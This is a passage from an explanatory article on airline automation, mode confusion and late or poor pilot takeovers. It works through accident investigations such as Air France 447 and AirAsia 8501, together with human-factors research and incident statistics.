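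The pilot flying still expected the autothrottle to keep the aircraft from getting too slow. It was on and would have done so in most other modes, but in hold mode it did not control speed, and its "wake up" function did not work. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the word HOLD on the annunciator.

At 500 feet, the aircraft was close to the right path and speed, at about 137 knots. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit safety organisation, calls these indications deceptive because the speed was dropping fast and the aircraft was about to sink below the path. The engines were at idle, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute instead of the roughly 700 needed to stay on the path. At that rate, it would descend 500 feet in 25 seconds. The crew realised they were low and slow at about 200 feet but did not start a go-around until they were below 100 feet,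 when the aircraft could no longer climb away in time. The stall warning sounded about four seconds before impact.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's mismanaged descent, the pilot's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control, inadequate monitoring of airspeed, and the late go-around. It listed the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, and Boeing's inadequate description of them, as contributing factors.

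An easyJet crew had a similar problem in an Airbus A320 at Paphos in Cyprus. FlightGlobal reports that they were in open descent mode, with the engines at idle, when the first officer disconnected the autopilot to turn toward the runway. The captain was busy with the radio and did not turn off the flight director, which left the autothrottle at idle. The speed fell until the aircraft's stall protection intervened, somewhere between 2,600 and 2,900 feet. The first officer handed control to a startled captain, and the crew went around safely. Both had received training on automation modes, and the first officer knew the risks of open descent. They had much more height than the Asiana crew, and their aircraft's low-speed protection worked in the mode they were in.

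### Alice Springs, 2023: 36 seconds

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) published second-by-second data for an Embraer 190 that descended steeply near Alice Springs on 24 August 2023 with 67 people on board. A controller had offered the crew a shorter route late in the descent, and they thought they were too high for it. They extended the speedbrakes, flaps and landing gear to increase drag, and used flight level change mode.

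Because of the extra drag, the autopilot had to lower the nose to hold the selected speed. As the landing gear locked into place, the first officer, who was flying, accidentally changed the mode to flight path angle. The autopilot then held the aircraft's current slope of about 15 degrees, five times as steep as a normal approach.

| Time | Event | Height above ground | Descent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
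| 16:22:54 | Mode changes to flight path angle | 2,290 ft | 3,056 ft/min |
| 16:22:57 | Autopilot starts to capture the selected altitude | 2,100 ft | 3,346 ft/min |
| 16:23:00 | First officer selects a higher altitude | 1,843 ft | 3,075 ft/min |
| 16:23:01 | Mode reverts to flight path angle | 1,809 ft | 3,000 ft/min |
| 16:23:12 | First officer disconnects the autopilot | 1,498 ft | 2,973 ft/min |
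| 16:23:19 | Descent stops | 1,361 ft | none |

The first officer selected the higher altitude to stop the descent, but this kept the aircraft descending. The autopilot was already starting to level off at 3,300 feet above sea level, a phase called capture. On this aircraft, changing the selected altitude during capture cancels the capture, and the autopilot goes back to holding the current slope. On the aircraft that Mauro and colleagues described to pilots, changing the selected altitude during capture has no effect. A pilot who has learned how one type works could therefore easily be wrong about another.

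At 16:23:01 the aircraft was about 1,800 feet above the ground and descending at 3,000 feet per minute. If it had kept descending at that rate over level ground, the time to impact would have been:

1,800 ÷ 3,000 = 0.6 minutes = 36 seconds

The crew used half of the 36 seconds they had, taking 11 to disconnect the autopilot and another 7 to stop the descent. Descending at the airline's normal limit for that height, about 2,000 feet per minute, would have given them 54 seconds.

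For those first 11 seconds the ground was falling away beneath the aircraft, so it lost less height above the ground than altitude. But a nearby ridge rose to 3,145 feet above sea level, only 171 feet below the aircraft's lowest altitude. The captain, who was watching the terrain and not the modes, told the ATSB that the flight never felt in danger. A controller noticed the low altitude and issued a terrain alert, but the aircraft was already climbing.

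### Brisbane and Darwin: losing the approach mode

On 9 May 2024, the captain of another Embraer 190 was hand-flying a night approach to Brisbane, following the flight director. The ATSB's *Unstable approach involving Embraer 190, VH-UZI* (2025) describes how the captain asked the first officer to set a reference line on the display to 3 degrees, the angle of the glideslope. The first officer needed the button labelled FPR but, at about 460 feet above the airport, pressed FPA, which selects flight path angle mode. The flight director then stopped guiding the captain along the runway's radio beams.

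Both pilots saw that something had changed. The captain could have continued without the flight director, since separate pointers still showed the aircraft's position relative to the beams. Instead, they spent about 10 seconds trying to get the approach mode back, and the aircraft sank below the glideslope. At about 300 feet it was descending at 1,139 feet per minute, a rate at which it would have reached the ground in about 16 seconds.

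The captain saw that they were low and raised the nose just before the ground proximity warning sounded. The aircraft had gone 60 to 70 feet below the glideslope. The airline required its pilots to climb away if this warning sounded at night, but the captain continued and landed.

The ATSB's *Unstable approach involving Embraer E190, VH-UYO near Darwin Airport, Northern Territory* (2025) describes an approach on 12 February 2025. The captain was flying in cloud with the autopilot on and had armed approach mode. At 3,000 feet the localizer mode became active, but within about a second the automation reverted to two basic modes that hold the aircraft's current bank and slope. The aircraft was banking 20 degrees to the right, so it kept turning right, away from the course.

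The first officer was very surprised to see the basic modes. The captain selected heading mode about 14 seconds later to turn back, but the aircraft overshot the course on the other side. Before the aircraft reached about 600 feet, the vertical mode had changed seven times and the crew had changed the selected altitude 11 times. The captain did not re-arm approach mode until more than two and a half minutes after the reversion. The airline's procedures told pilots to disconnect the autopilot if the aircraft did not perform as expected, but the captain left it on until 212 feet.

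At 1,000 feet the aircraft was 29 knots too fast, above the glideslope and descending at 1,582 feet per minute. The airline's rules required a go-around, but the captain believed the crew could continue to 500 feet because they could now see the ground. The ATSB cites a Flight Safety Foundation survey in which crews continued more than 97% of approaches that failed to meet such rules. Most of these landings are uneventful, which makes the next crew more likely to continue.

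Nobody has established why the mode reverted at Darwin. Embraer concluded that the displays had not yet switched to the localizer signal when the autopilot captured it, which made the capture invalid. Honeywell, which made the flight management software, replied that the recorder had sampled too slowly to tell. The captain thought the mode had probably been disarmed by a second press of the approach button, after a second clearance from the controller. But that clearance came about 50 seconds after the reversion, and the second press would have had to fall within a second of the capture. The ATSB left both explanations open. The captain's account fits the recorded times poorly, so Embraer's seems more likely.

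### Hervey Bay, 2025: the right mode on the wrong path

A Jetstar A320 approached Hervey Bay in Queensland too steeply on 11 August 2025. The autopilot was following the vertical path in the flight management system, as the crew intended, and no mode had changed unexpectedly, but the path was wrong. The ATSB's *Unstable approach involving Airbus A320, VH-VQL, Hervey Bay Airport, Queensland* (2026) attributes this to a software fault that Airbus already knew about. If a crew told the system to fly directly to a point when they were close to starting their descent, it could miscalculate the distance left to fly. On this flight, the fault produced a slope of 4.35 degrees instead of 3, and the displays showed the aircraft exactly on path.

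To the pilots, the runway looked too far below them. They attributed this to the runway being narrower than usual, which can make a correct approach look high. Lights beside the runway would have shown them the true slope of their approach, but the lights were off. The first officer had tried to switch them on by radio but used an outdated sequence of transmissions.

Checking the aircraft's height against its distance from the runway would have exposed the error. An aircraft on a 3-degree slope should be about 300 feet above the runway for each nautical mile left to fly, or about 2,100 feet at 7 miles. This one was at 3,214 feet. The crew did not make this check, which their airline required on a full instrument approach but not on a visual one. After the first officer called out the high descent rate, the captain disconnected the autopilot at 338 feet and landed firmly. Both pilots were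 uncomfortable with the approach, but they found the cause only afterwards, in the aircraft's manuals.

### Who changed the mode, who noticed and what restored control

| Flight | What changed the mode | Who noticed | What restored control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagoya | First officer, by accident | Captain, at once | Nothing |
| Amsterdam | Autothrottle, using a false height | Nobody before the stall warning | Nothing; full thrust came too late |
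| San Francisco | Autothrottle, after a pilot closed the thrust levers | Nobody; crew saw the low speed at about 200 ft | Nothing; go-around came too late |
| Alice Springs | First officer, by accident; then a reversion | Nobody; crew saw the high descent rate | First officer disconnected the autopilot and climbed |
| Brisbane | First officer, by accident | Both pilots, at once | Captain, already flying by hand, raised the nose |
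| Darwin | Software or captain | First officer, at once | Captain used heading mode, then re-armed approach mode |
| Hervey Bay | No unexpected change; the path was wrong | Both pilots thought they looked high | Captain disconnected the autopilot |

Accidental button presses caused more of these cases than the phrase "misread the mode" implies. The first officer at Brisbane, for example, understood the situation and knew which button to press. Mode confusion describes the Amsterdam and San Francisco crews much better, because both were relying on an autothrottle that was no longer holding their speed.

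At Nagoya, Brisbane and Darwin, a pilot noticed the mode change almost immediately, but the crew then tried to work with the automation or correct its settings while the flight path deteriorated. Flying by hand ended the problem at Alice Springs, Brisbane and Hervey Bay, which fits Airbus's advice to use more direct control when the automation does something unexpected. But hand flying did not save the Nagoya crew, who took over an aircraft that was already badly out of trim. Investigators chose these seven flights for their seriousness, so the flights cannot show how often the advice works.

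### Pilot error or design?

The sharpest disagreement is over the Amsterdam crash. Boeing had known since at least 2004 that a false altimeter reading could trigger retard flare mode in the air. Its safety review board discussed two such cases that year, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After statistical analysis and simulator tests, Boeing concluded that this was not a safety problem because pilots had enough warnings to intervene in time.

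After the crash, the Dutch Safety Board asked Boeing whether pilots should have a procedure for an altimeter failure in flight. Boeing answered that a checklist has to start from a failure the crew can readily identify, and this one produced no alert. It also argued that pilots should not have to stop using a system when a second altimeter was available as a backup. But the backup took over only if the system detected the fault, and on this flight it did not. The Board accepted that a checklist might be the wrong place for the information, but thought Boeing should have told airlines and pilots about the problem in 2004.

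Other commentators put more weight on the crew. The Flight Safety Foundation stresses that they departed from standard procedures and, above all, disregarded signs that they should go around. James Albright, a pilot who writes about accidents, complains that the Board blamed Boeing and mentioned the crew "as if they were bystanders to the crash". This is a little unfair, since the Board's conclusion does name the crew's failures. Albright's *Case Study Turkish Airlines 1951* adds that the same aircraft's autothrottle had gone into retard mode on two earlier flights. Dekker's *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009), written for the Board, instead treats the crash as an automation surprise and examines how training left pilots with "buggy mental models".

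The record of earlier faults supports both sides. Flight data showed several times as many false altimeter readings as pilots had reported, so Boeing judged the risk from incomplete figures. But the unreported cases ended safely, which is some evidence that crews could usually cope. The stronger criticism of Boeing is that coping most of the time was not good enough. Its defence depended on pilots noticing a falling speed, and they were least likely to notice it when they were busy and idle thrust looked normal.

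The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission held the Nagoya crew responsible for their decisions but doubted that training alone could prevent a repeat. It reasoned that people think less clearly in an emergency, and that pilots rarely use some of the functions involved. It therefore asked China Airlines to improve its training, and the French authorities and Airbus to review the automation's design. After Asiana 214, the NTSB (2014) took a similar view. Its acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said that good piloting includes watching for surprises and taking control when needed, and that good design includes "minimizing surprises and uncertainties".

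On the Brisbane flight, the ATSB classed the first officer's mistake as a slip, meaning a wrong action taken with the right intention. Embraer had received no other reports of pilots confusing the two buttons, and the ATSB took this as a sign that the layout was not a significant problem. The lack of reports is weak evidence, because pilots have little reason to report pressing a wrong button when they correct it in a second or two, and many did not report even the altimeter faults on the 737. The button labels differ by one letter and both functions use the same knob, so the design at least makes the slip easier.

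Hervey Bay is the clearest case for fixing the equipment. Pilots could avoid the fault by following a procedure in their manual, but the manual listed nearly 40 known abnormal behaviours, and this crew had read about this one and forgotten it. Airbus had offered corrected software in December 2020. Jetstar waited because the update needed a different navigation database and the airline expected a better version within a year or two. That version never became available for its fleet, and Jetstar did not revisit the decision, so its crews had to remember the procedure for nearly five years. After the incident, the airline said it would install the corrected software.

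## Why do pilots take over late, or take over badly?

To take over, pilots have to notice the problem, diagnose it, decide what to do and act, and they can lose time at each step. At Brisbane, both pilots saw at once that the mode had changed, but the aircraft still sank below the glideslope.

How quickly a pilot notices a problem depends largely on the signal. The warnings for an autopilot disconnection are hard to miss, but a slowly falling speed triggers no alert until it reaches a warning threshold. Diagnosing the problem depends on what the pilot has experienced before. According to BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), the French investigation authority's account of the loss of Air France flight 447, pilots who have experienced a failure often respond to it automatically, and pilots who recognise it can apply the right procedure. Otherwise, they have to revise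 their whole picture of the situation, which is slow and leaves little attention for flying.

Pilots take longer to decide when several procedures seem to fit, or when each pilot is waiting for the other. Acting also takes time, because a jet engine needs several seconds to go from idle to full thrust, and the other pilot may be moving the controls the opposite way.

Pilots do not always take these steps in order. They are trained to fly the aircraft first, so the pilot flying usually takes the controls before anyone knows what has failed. This is sensible because an aircraft with nobody flying it can get into trouble within seconds. But it also means a pilot can take over immediately and do the wrong thing.

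### Watching for something that rarely happens

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed targets late in a shift. He had people watch a pointer step around a blank clock face for two hours and respond whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

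In *Thoughts in Flight* (2014), Stephen Casner of NASA and the psychologist Jonathan Schooler had 18 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator using two levels of automation. They interrupted the pilots from time to time to ask what they were thinking about. With more automation, the share of thoughts about the immediate task fell from 50% to 27%, and the share about the flight more broadly, such as planning ahead, rose from 29% to 56%.

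That is largely what automation is supposed to achieve. The remaining thoughts had nothing to do with the flight. Calculated by subtraction, they made up 17% with more automation and 21% with less, so automation did not simply make pilots daydream. Whether the flight was going well mattered more. Pilots reported unrelated thoughts 21% of the time when everything was going to plan and 7% when it was not. The figure was highest, at 25%, when they were not interacting with the automation.

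For *Vigilance Impossible* (2015), Casner and Schooler observed airline pilots doing routine monitoring. Unlike Mackworth's subjects, the pilots did not get worse over time. They missed things after other tasks interrupted them. When nothing interrupted them, their minds wandered, mostly at moments when it would do little harm. But when no such moment came, their minds wandered anyway and they missed things. The pilots knew researchers were watching, which probably made them more careful than usual.

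These results suggest that telling pilots to concentrate harder will not help much. The Amsterdam crew failed to notice their falling speed while finishing a checklist, the kind of interruption that Casner and Schooler describe.

### What automation leaves for the pilot

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the wider problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote mainly about industrial plants, but her argument applies equally to aircraft. Designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, then leave people to watch the machine and do whatever the designers could not automate.

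Bainbridge saw several difficulties in having people monitor a machine and take over from it. Staying vigilant is hard, and people may be unable to judge the machine's decisions if it was installed because it makes better decisions than they do. They also lose skills they seldom use, yet they have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

Bainbridge also pointed out that people who control a process by hand build up a sense of its current state and how it responds. In the plants she studied, operators would arrive a quarter to half an hour before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from automation in an emergency has no such chance to prepare. She also warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it until the problem is too large to correct.

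China Airlines flight 006 was an example two years later. On 19 February 1985, the Boeing 747SP was flying from Taipei to Los Angeles with 274 people on board. It was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when the outer engine on the right wing lost power. Uneven thrust from the remaining engines turned the nose to the right, which tended to drop the right wing.

A pilot flying by hand would correct this with the rudder. The autopilot could not use the rudder this way, so it turned the control wheel further and further to the left to hold the wings level. It also held the altitude by raising the nose as the aircraft slowed. The captain did not apply rudder either. He and the flight engineer were concentrating on the engine and the falling speed.

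After a few minutes the captain disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose and gain speed. With nothing holding the left wing down, the aircraft rolled right, went past the vertical and dived into cloud. The crew regained control below the cloud and levelled off at about 9,500 feet, having lost more than 30,000 feet in about two and a half minutes. Two people were seriously injured, and the aircraft landed at San Francisco with parts of its tail missing.

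The NTSB attributed the accident to the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments, and cited his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. The autopilot had hidden only part of the problem, since the control wheel in front of him was well over to the left. But the aircraft was flying almost level, which made it easy to think the engine was the only problem. When the captain disconnected the autopilot, he took over an aircraft that was already close to going out of control.

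### Startle and surprise

Startle and surprise are different, although pilots and investigators often use the words interchangeably. Startle is a reflex. A sudden, intense stimulus such as a thunderclap makes a person blink and tense their muscles within a fraction of a second, and this can happen even to a pilot who knew there was a storm nearby. The reflex is over in a second or two, although a racing heart may last longer. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expected and what they observe, and it lasts until they can make sense of the difference. A silent failure can surprise a pilot without startling them.

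Annemarie Landman and colleagues, Dutch researchers who based a model of pilot behaviour on this distinction, tested the effect of surprise in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017). An aircraft stalls when its angle of attack, the angle at which its wings meet the air, becomes too steep and the wings lose much of their lift. To recover, the pilot must push the nose down, even if the aircraft is already descending. Twenty airline pilots practised this in a moving simulator, then each had to recover from one stall they expected and one they did not.

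The pilots followed the recovery procedure significantly less well when the stall was unexpected. Lack of skill is a poor explanation, because the same pilots were tested in both conditions, in the same simulator, with the procedure fresh in their minds. Surprise probably has a larger effect on an airline flight, where a pilot may not have practised a stall for months and has real reason to be afraid.

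Pilots also don't choose an unexpected handover, and *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether choice makes a difference. Twenty-four US Army aviators did four sessions of computer tasks, with automation that could take over some of the work when a model estimated that they needed help. In some sessions the automation took over by itself, and in others the pilot had to agree first. Pilots kept a much better understanding of the situation across these changes when they had agreed to them.

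Vogl and colleagues also found, less intuitively, that a display explaining what the automation was doing, and why, increased the pilots' workload and made them worse at monitoring. They recommend simple displays by default, with explanations available on demand. Their study used desk-based tasks and focused on automation taking work from the pilot, whereas an autopilot disconnection gives work back. It therefore offers only indirect evidence on emergency takeovers, but it does suggest that adding information to the screen can hinder pilots.

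### Air France 447: an immediate takeover

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. It had been cruising at 35,000 feet at night, near storms. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two first officers at the controls. Ice crystals then probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the speed readings became inconsistent.

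The autopilot disconnected, then the autothrust. The flight control computers switched from "normal law" to "alternate law", a set of control rules without the usual protection against stalling. The aircraft crashed 4 minutes and 23 seconds later. The times below come from the BEA's reconstruction.

| Seconds after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Pilot flying takes the controls; aircraft rolls 8 degrees to the right in two seconds |
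| 5 to 8 | Stall warning sounds twice, briefly |
| 11 | Pilot monitoring says they have lost the speeds; pilot flying is raising the nose toward 11 degrees |
| 13 to 20 | Pilot monitoring reads out failure messages |
| 20 to 32 | Pilot monitoring notices the climb and tells his colleague to descend; the nose comes down a little |
| 31 | Left speed display works again and shows 223 knots, about 50 knots slower than before |
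| 45 | Pilot monitoring starts calling the captain |
| 46 | Stall warning starts to sound continuously; pilot flying selects full thrust and pulls the nose up |
| 61 | Right speed display works again and shows 185 knots; the aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet |
| 92 | Pilot monitoring takes control; his colleague takes it back almost at once |
| 97 | Captain returns; aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
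| 132 | Pilot flying pushes the nose down; the stall warning, which had stopped, starts again |
| 222 | Both pilots move their sticks; pilot flying tells his colleague to take the controls |
| 252 | Ground proximity warning sounds |
| 263 | Impact |

The pilot flying noticed the disconnection and took the controls almost immediately, but he handled them badly. He moved the stick from side to side, nearly as far as it would go, and pulled it back. The BEA's simulation showed that if he had left the stick alone, the aircraft would gradually have rolled to the left but stayed close to its original altitude.

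The BEA thinks that startle and emotional shock explain the force of the pilot's first reaction. The blocked probes had also made the displayed altitude drop by about 300 feet, so he may have been trying to climb back to his earlier altitude. It is much harder to explain why he kept the nose high, because the climb lasted most of a minute and a reflex lasts only a second or two. The BEA suggests several possible reasons, including that he was absorbed in controlling the roll, that he was acting on an earlier wish to climb above the clouds, or that trying to understand the failure left him with no attention for flying. The recordings don't show which is right.

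Both pilots realised that they had lost their speed readings, but neither called for the procedure for that failure, which was to turn off the remaining automation and set a known nose angle and thrust. The screen listed consequences of the failure, such as the loss of autothrust and the change to alternate law, and showed a maximum speed but no minimum. None of the messages reported that the measured speeds disagreed. In the pilots' simulator training a few months earlier, the same failure had come without any messages.

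The stall warning should have overridden this confusion. A recorded voice repeated "stall" continuously for 54 seconds, yet neither pilot mentioned it. They may not have registered it, because an alert for leaving the selected altitude had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the stall warning began. The BEA also cites research showing that people under heavy workload tend to favour what they see over what they hear.

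If the pilot flying did hear the warning, he had reasons to doubt it. The flight director, which the crew had not switched off, was indicating a climb. He appears to have thought the aircraft was going too fast, since he later said so and tried to extend the speedbrakes. He may also have believed an Airbus could not stall, which is nearly true in normal law but not in alternate law.

The pilot monitoring did better for a time. He worked out from the instruments that they were climbing and repeatedly told his colleague to go down. The BEA considered these instructions imprecise but sufficient. Then the nose came down from about 11 degrees to 6, and he went back to diagnosing the failure. The two sidesticks on this aircraft do not move together, so he could not easily see that his colleague was still pulling back.

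The captain had even less information. When he came back, the aircraft was at about 35,000 feet, where he had left it, but it had climbed 3,000 feet and fallen back while he was away. The stall warning stopped within seconds of his return because it depends on angle of attack readings, which the computers reject when the measured speed is below 60 knots. So when the pilot flying finally lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the speed readings recovered and the warning came back.

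### Crews who kept the aircraft level

The BEA compared the flight with 13 other cases in which A330s or A340s had lost reliable speed readings in cruise. The autopilot disconnected in all of them, and the stall warning sounded in nine. None of the aircraft stalled. They stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude, apart from five deliberate descents.

Four of these crews failed to identify the problem as unreliable airspeed, and the BEA found no sign that any of the 13 applied the procedure. The takeovers still worked because the pilots gave priority to the flight path, either keeping the nose near its cruising angle or descending. This kept the aircraft steady, so they had a few minutes to find out what was wrong.

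In November 2003, the autopilot disconnected on another A330, flown by the Brazilian airline TAM. Both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them all the way, and the nose eventually rose to 13 degrees above the horizon. The stall warning sounded several times, and each time the crew pushed the nose down, so hard that the occupants briefly felt negative g. The altitude varied by less than 600 feet over the four minutes. This crew made the same initial mistake as the pilot on Air France 447, but survived because they responded to the stall warning.

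### AirAsia 8501: two pilots, two sticks

On 28 December 2014, an Indonesia AirAsia A320 flying from Surabaya to Singapore crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 162 people on board. Its speed readings were working. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2015) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, traces the sequence of events to a cracked solder joint in the unit that limits how far the rudder can move.

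The fault produced the same caution four times during the flight. The crew followed the on-screen instructions for the first three. After the fourth, the flight recorder data matched a pattern from three days earlier, when someone on the ground had pulled the circuit breakers for the two computers involved. That day, the captain had watched an engineer reset the breakers and asked whether he could do it himself. The engineer said he could when the on-screen instructions called for it.

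Interrupting both computers disconnected the autopilot and autothrust and put the aircraft into alternate law. The rudder moved 2 degrees to the left and the aircraft began to roll. Nobody touched a sidestick for nine seconds, and by then the aircraft had banked to about 54 degrees. One of the breakers is behind the first officer's seat, so if the captain pulled it, he would have been out of position to help.

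The first officer, who was the pilot flying, then reacted much as his counterpart on Air France 447 had. He corrected the roll sharply and pulled back, and the aircraft climbed at up to 11,000 feet per minute. The stall warning sounded 34 seconds after the disconnection. The aircraft peaked at 38,500 feet, rolled to 104 degrees and fell. By 29,000 feet its wings were level again, but it stayed stalled until it hit the water, and he held the stick back for most of that time.

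The captain moved his own stick for two seconds at 19 seconds after the disconnection and again at 31 seconds, but did not use it continuously until 45 seconds. AVweb's *Air Asia Report* summarises the investigators' conclusion that he gave "ambiguous commands" and failed to take over the controls. One command was "pull down", which a frightened pilot could take as an instruction to pull.

To take over an Airbus from the other pilot, a pilot should say "I have control" and hold down a button that disables the other stick. Otherwise the computers add the two inputs, so a push and a pull largely cancel out. The captain's late inputs therefore could not overcome the first officer's pulling. Pilots sometimes use both sticks by accident in less serious circumstances. ATSB's *Dual input alert during A321 go-around following long flare and lateral deviation* (2026) reports that a Jetstar crew did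 so at Sydney in June 2025.

### Sydney, 2026: a disconnection with the protections working

On the night of 10 August 2026, another Jetstar A321 was descending toward Sydney in turbulence when its autopilot disconnected and the aircraft began to climb. BEA's preliminary notice, *Serious incident to the Airbus A321 registered VH-OFS operated by Jetstar Airways*, called both the disconnection and the climb "uncommanded", which is accurate but makes the aircraft sound faulty.

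ATSB's *Turbulence event involving Airbus A321, VH-OFS, 27 km south of Sydney Airport* (2026) describes an aircraft that met a strong downdraft, and the autopilot raised the nose to compensate. Seven seconds later the aircraft flew into an updraft of about 2,200 feet per minute. The raised nose and the updraft together increased the angle of attack until the stall protection activated and, as designed, disconnected the autopilot. With nobody touching the stick, the protection held the angle of attack at a safe value, and the aircraft climbed at up to 3,500 feet per minute.

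The first officer, who was flying, tried to re-engage the autopilot, but it disconnected again after a second. At about the same moment the captain took control and pushed the stick fully forward. The ATSB wrote that this happened 11 seconds after the first disconnection, but the times it recorded are nine seconds apart. The nose-up pitch peaked at 17 degrees and the altitude at 4,110 feet, about 500 feet above where the trouble began. The captain engaged the second autopilot 12 seconds after his first input, and the crew landed normally.

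The ATSB discontinued its investigation on 22 September 2026. It concluded that the protections had worked as designed and that the crew had responded "promptly and appropriately", and it did not expect further work to reveal a wider safety problem. It will therefore not analyse in detail what the pilots understood during those nine seconds, or why the first officer reached for the autopilot before the stick.

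The captain at Sydney also had an easier aircraft to take over. The autothrust was still on, the speed readings were correct, and the stall protection was keeping the aircraft below the angle at which it would stall. The crews of Air France 447 and AirAsia 8501 lost the autopilot and the stall protection together, so they had to fly by hand without that protection.

### Does hindsight make a takeover look late?

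Anyone who knows how a flight ended can pick out on the recording the second at which the crew should have acted, but the crew did not know which of many signals would matter. The BEA tried to correct for this hindsight by asking whether another crew in the same position would probably have done the same.

In its comparison with other flights, crews normally failed to apply the unreliable airspeed procedure, so it is unfair to treat this as a failing particular to the Air France crew. Doubting the stall warning was also common. But most crews did not pull the nose up and keep it there. The fourteen comparison flights, including the TAM one, are too few to show how often a crew would make that mistake, and because all of them ended safely, they cannot show how close other crews came to disaster.

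What was normal also matters in court. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), a Paris appeal court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter on 21 May 2026 and held them "solely and entirely responsible". A lower court had acquitted them in 2023, but the presiding judge on appeal said it had overlooked the causal chain that led to the pilots' actions. Airbus, which blames the crew's decisions, said it would appeal.

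The court's reasoning fits the evidence that many crews struggled with this failure, but "solely" is hard to reconcile with the flights on which pilots kept control. A company can still be at fault for leaving crews unprepared, even if most of them would have coped.

A fair measure of delay would start from a signal that pilots usually notice, not from the first trace of a problem in the recorded data, and end with the first action that improves the flight path. By that standard, the pilot on Air France 447 was not quick, even though he grabbed the stick in the first second, because his action made things worse. The measure should also account for how long the crew had. On AirAsia 8501, nine seconds passed before anyone moved a stick, and the aircraft was rolling at an average of 6 degrees per second with no stall protection. At Sydney, about nine seconds passed before the captain pushed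 his stick forward, but his aircraft was climbing away from the ground with its stall protection working.

The delay should be compared with how other pilots react when they have not been warned in advance. The BEA says that designers expect a crew to react to a stall warning within a few seconds, and certification more generally relies on assumed reaction times, but these assumptions are not evidence of what pilots can do. Landman's experiment comes closer to a fair test, because every pilot faced the same task with and without advance warning, and none was chosen because of an accident. However, a simulator cannot reproduce the fear of a real emergency, so the delays measured in the experiment are probably too short.

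## How common are mode confusion and automation surprise?

Airline pilots recall being surprised by automation about three times a year on average, and most of these surprises do no harm. Mode confusion is harder to count because a pilot can be wrong about a mode and never find out. Researchers can count only accidents, incidents that pilots choose to report, and mistakes that observers see in the cockpit. These sources give quite different impressions of the problem.

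### Accidents and incident reports

The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a panel of regulators, manufacturers, airlines, pilots and researchers, tried to combine all of these when it updated the FAA's 1996 report. It read 734 confidential reports that US pilots and controllers filed between 2001 and 2007, and investigators' reports on 26 accidents and 20 "major incidents" worldwide. Major incidents are events that an official board investigated but that did not meet the definition of an accident. Small teams reviewed each case and had to agree on which problems it involved.

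| Problem | Accidents (26) | Major incidents (20) | Incident reports (734) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation did something unexpected or unexplained | 46% | 60% | 38% |
| Pilots were "out of the loop" and unprepared to take control | 54% | 50% | 12% |
| Pilots did not understand the automation well enough | 34% | 30% | 5% |
| Pilots were overconfident in the automation | 27% | 15% | 19% |

The first row is the closest to automation surprise. The panel selected accidents that were relevant to how crews manage the flight path, so the 46% figure does not apply to all airline accidents. The 46% of accidents and the 60% of major incidents are also each only 12 cases, and one more case would raise either figure by 4 or 5 percentage points. Boards often chose to investigate the major incidents because equipment had failed in an unusual way, which would help explain why surprises were so frequent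 among them.

The percentages also depend on who wrote the report. Investigators blamed poor understanding of the automation in about a third of the accidents, but it appears in only 5% of the reports that pilots and controllers filed about their own experiences. Pilots may not know what they have misunderstood, or may not want to admit it.

The figures for modes are less reliable. In its main text, the Working Group gives mode selection errors as a factor in 27% of the accidents, which would be seven of the 26. But in its appendix, which breaks down the same category, it counts only two in the accidents (8%) and none in the major incidents. The Working Group does not explain the difference, so quoting the 27% without the lower figure would be unwise.

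Neither figure measures mode confusion. The slip at Brisbane would count as a mode selection error, but the Amsterdam crew's false belief about their autothrottle would not. Investigators also often lack the data to tell what a crew believed.

### What observers see on ordinary flights

The panel also had results from Line Operations Safety Audits of 9,155 flights worldwide. In these audits, trained observers ride on a random sample of an airline's flights and record what goes wrong and how the crew deals with it. Unlike accident files, the audits include uneventful flights, so they can give some idea of how often a problem occurs.

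The Working Group examined a sample of these audits in more detail. Observers rated the crew's management of the automation poor or marginal during the descent, approach and landing on 11.5% of flights. In 46.3% of those cases, the observer's account included some adverse consequence, a category that covered confusion as well as actual deviations from the flight path. About 40% of the cases with consequences involved confusion about a vertical mode. Multiplying these together gives a rough frequency:

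0.115 × 0.463 × 0.40 ≈ 0.021

That is about one flight in 50. The panel did not make this calculation, and it probably underestimates mode confusion overall. It leaves out the climb, confusion about lateral modes and the flights on which the observer thought the crew did well enough. Observers also cannot see a false belief that a pilot never acts on or mentions. However, the observers came from the airlines they were auditing and may have differed in strictness.

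Most of the automation mistakes that observers recorded had no further consequences. Crews caught and dealt with 52% of them before they led to anything else, and another 11% had no consequences even though crews didn't catch and deal with them. The remaining 37% were associated with a further error or an "undesired aircraft state", such as the wrong speed or altitude.

In both the audits and the incident reports, problems were most common toward the end of the flight. Observers recorded 47% of automation errors during descent, approach and landing, and 8% in cruise. Trippe and Mauro found that 55% of the surprises in their incident reports happened during arrival and approach, compared with 13% in cruise. Pilots have more changes to make near the airport, and they may discover mistakes there that they made much earlier in the flight.

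### What pilots remember

The estimate of three surprises a year comes from the survey of 200 pilots in the Netherlands that *Models of Automation Surprise* used to compare complacency with sense-making. The median pilot flew 28 flights a month, or 336 a year if we ignore holidays, so three surprises a year is one in every 112 flights.

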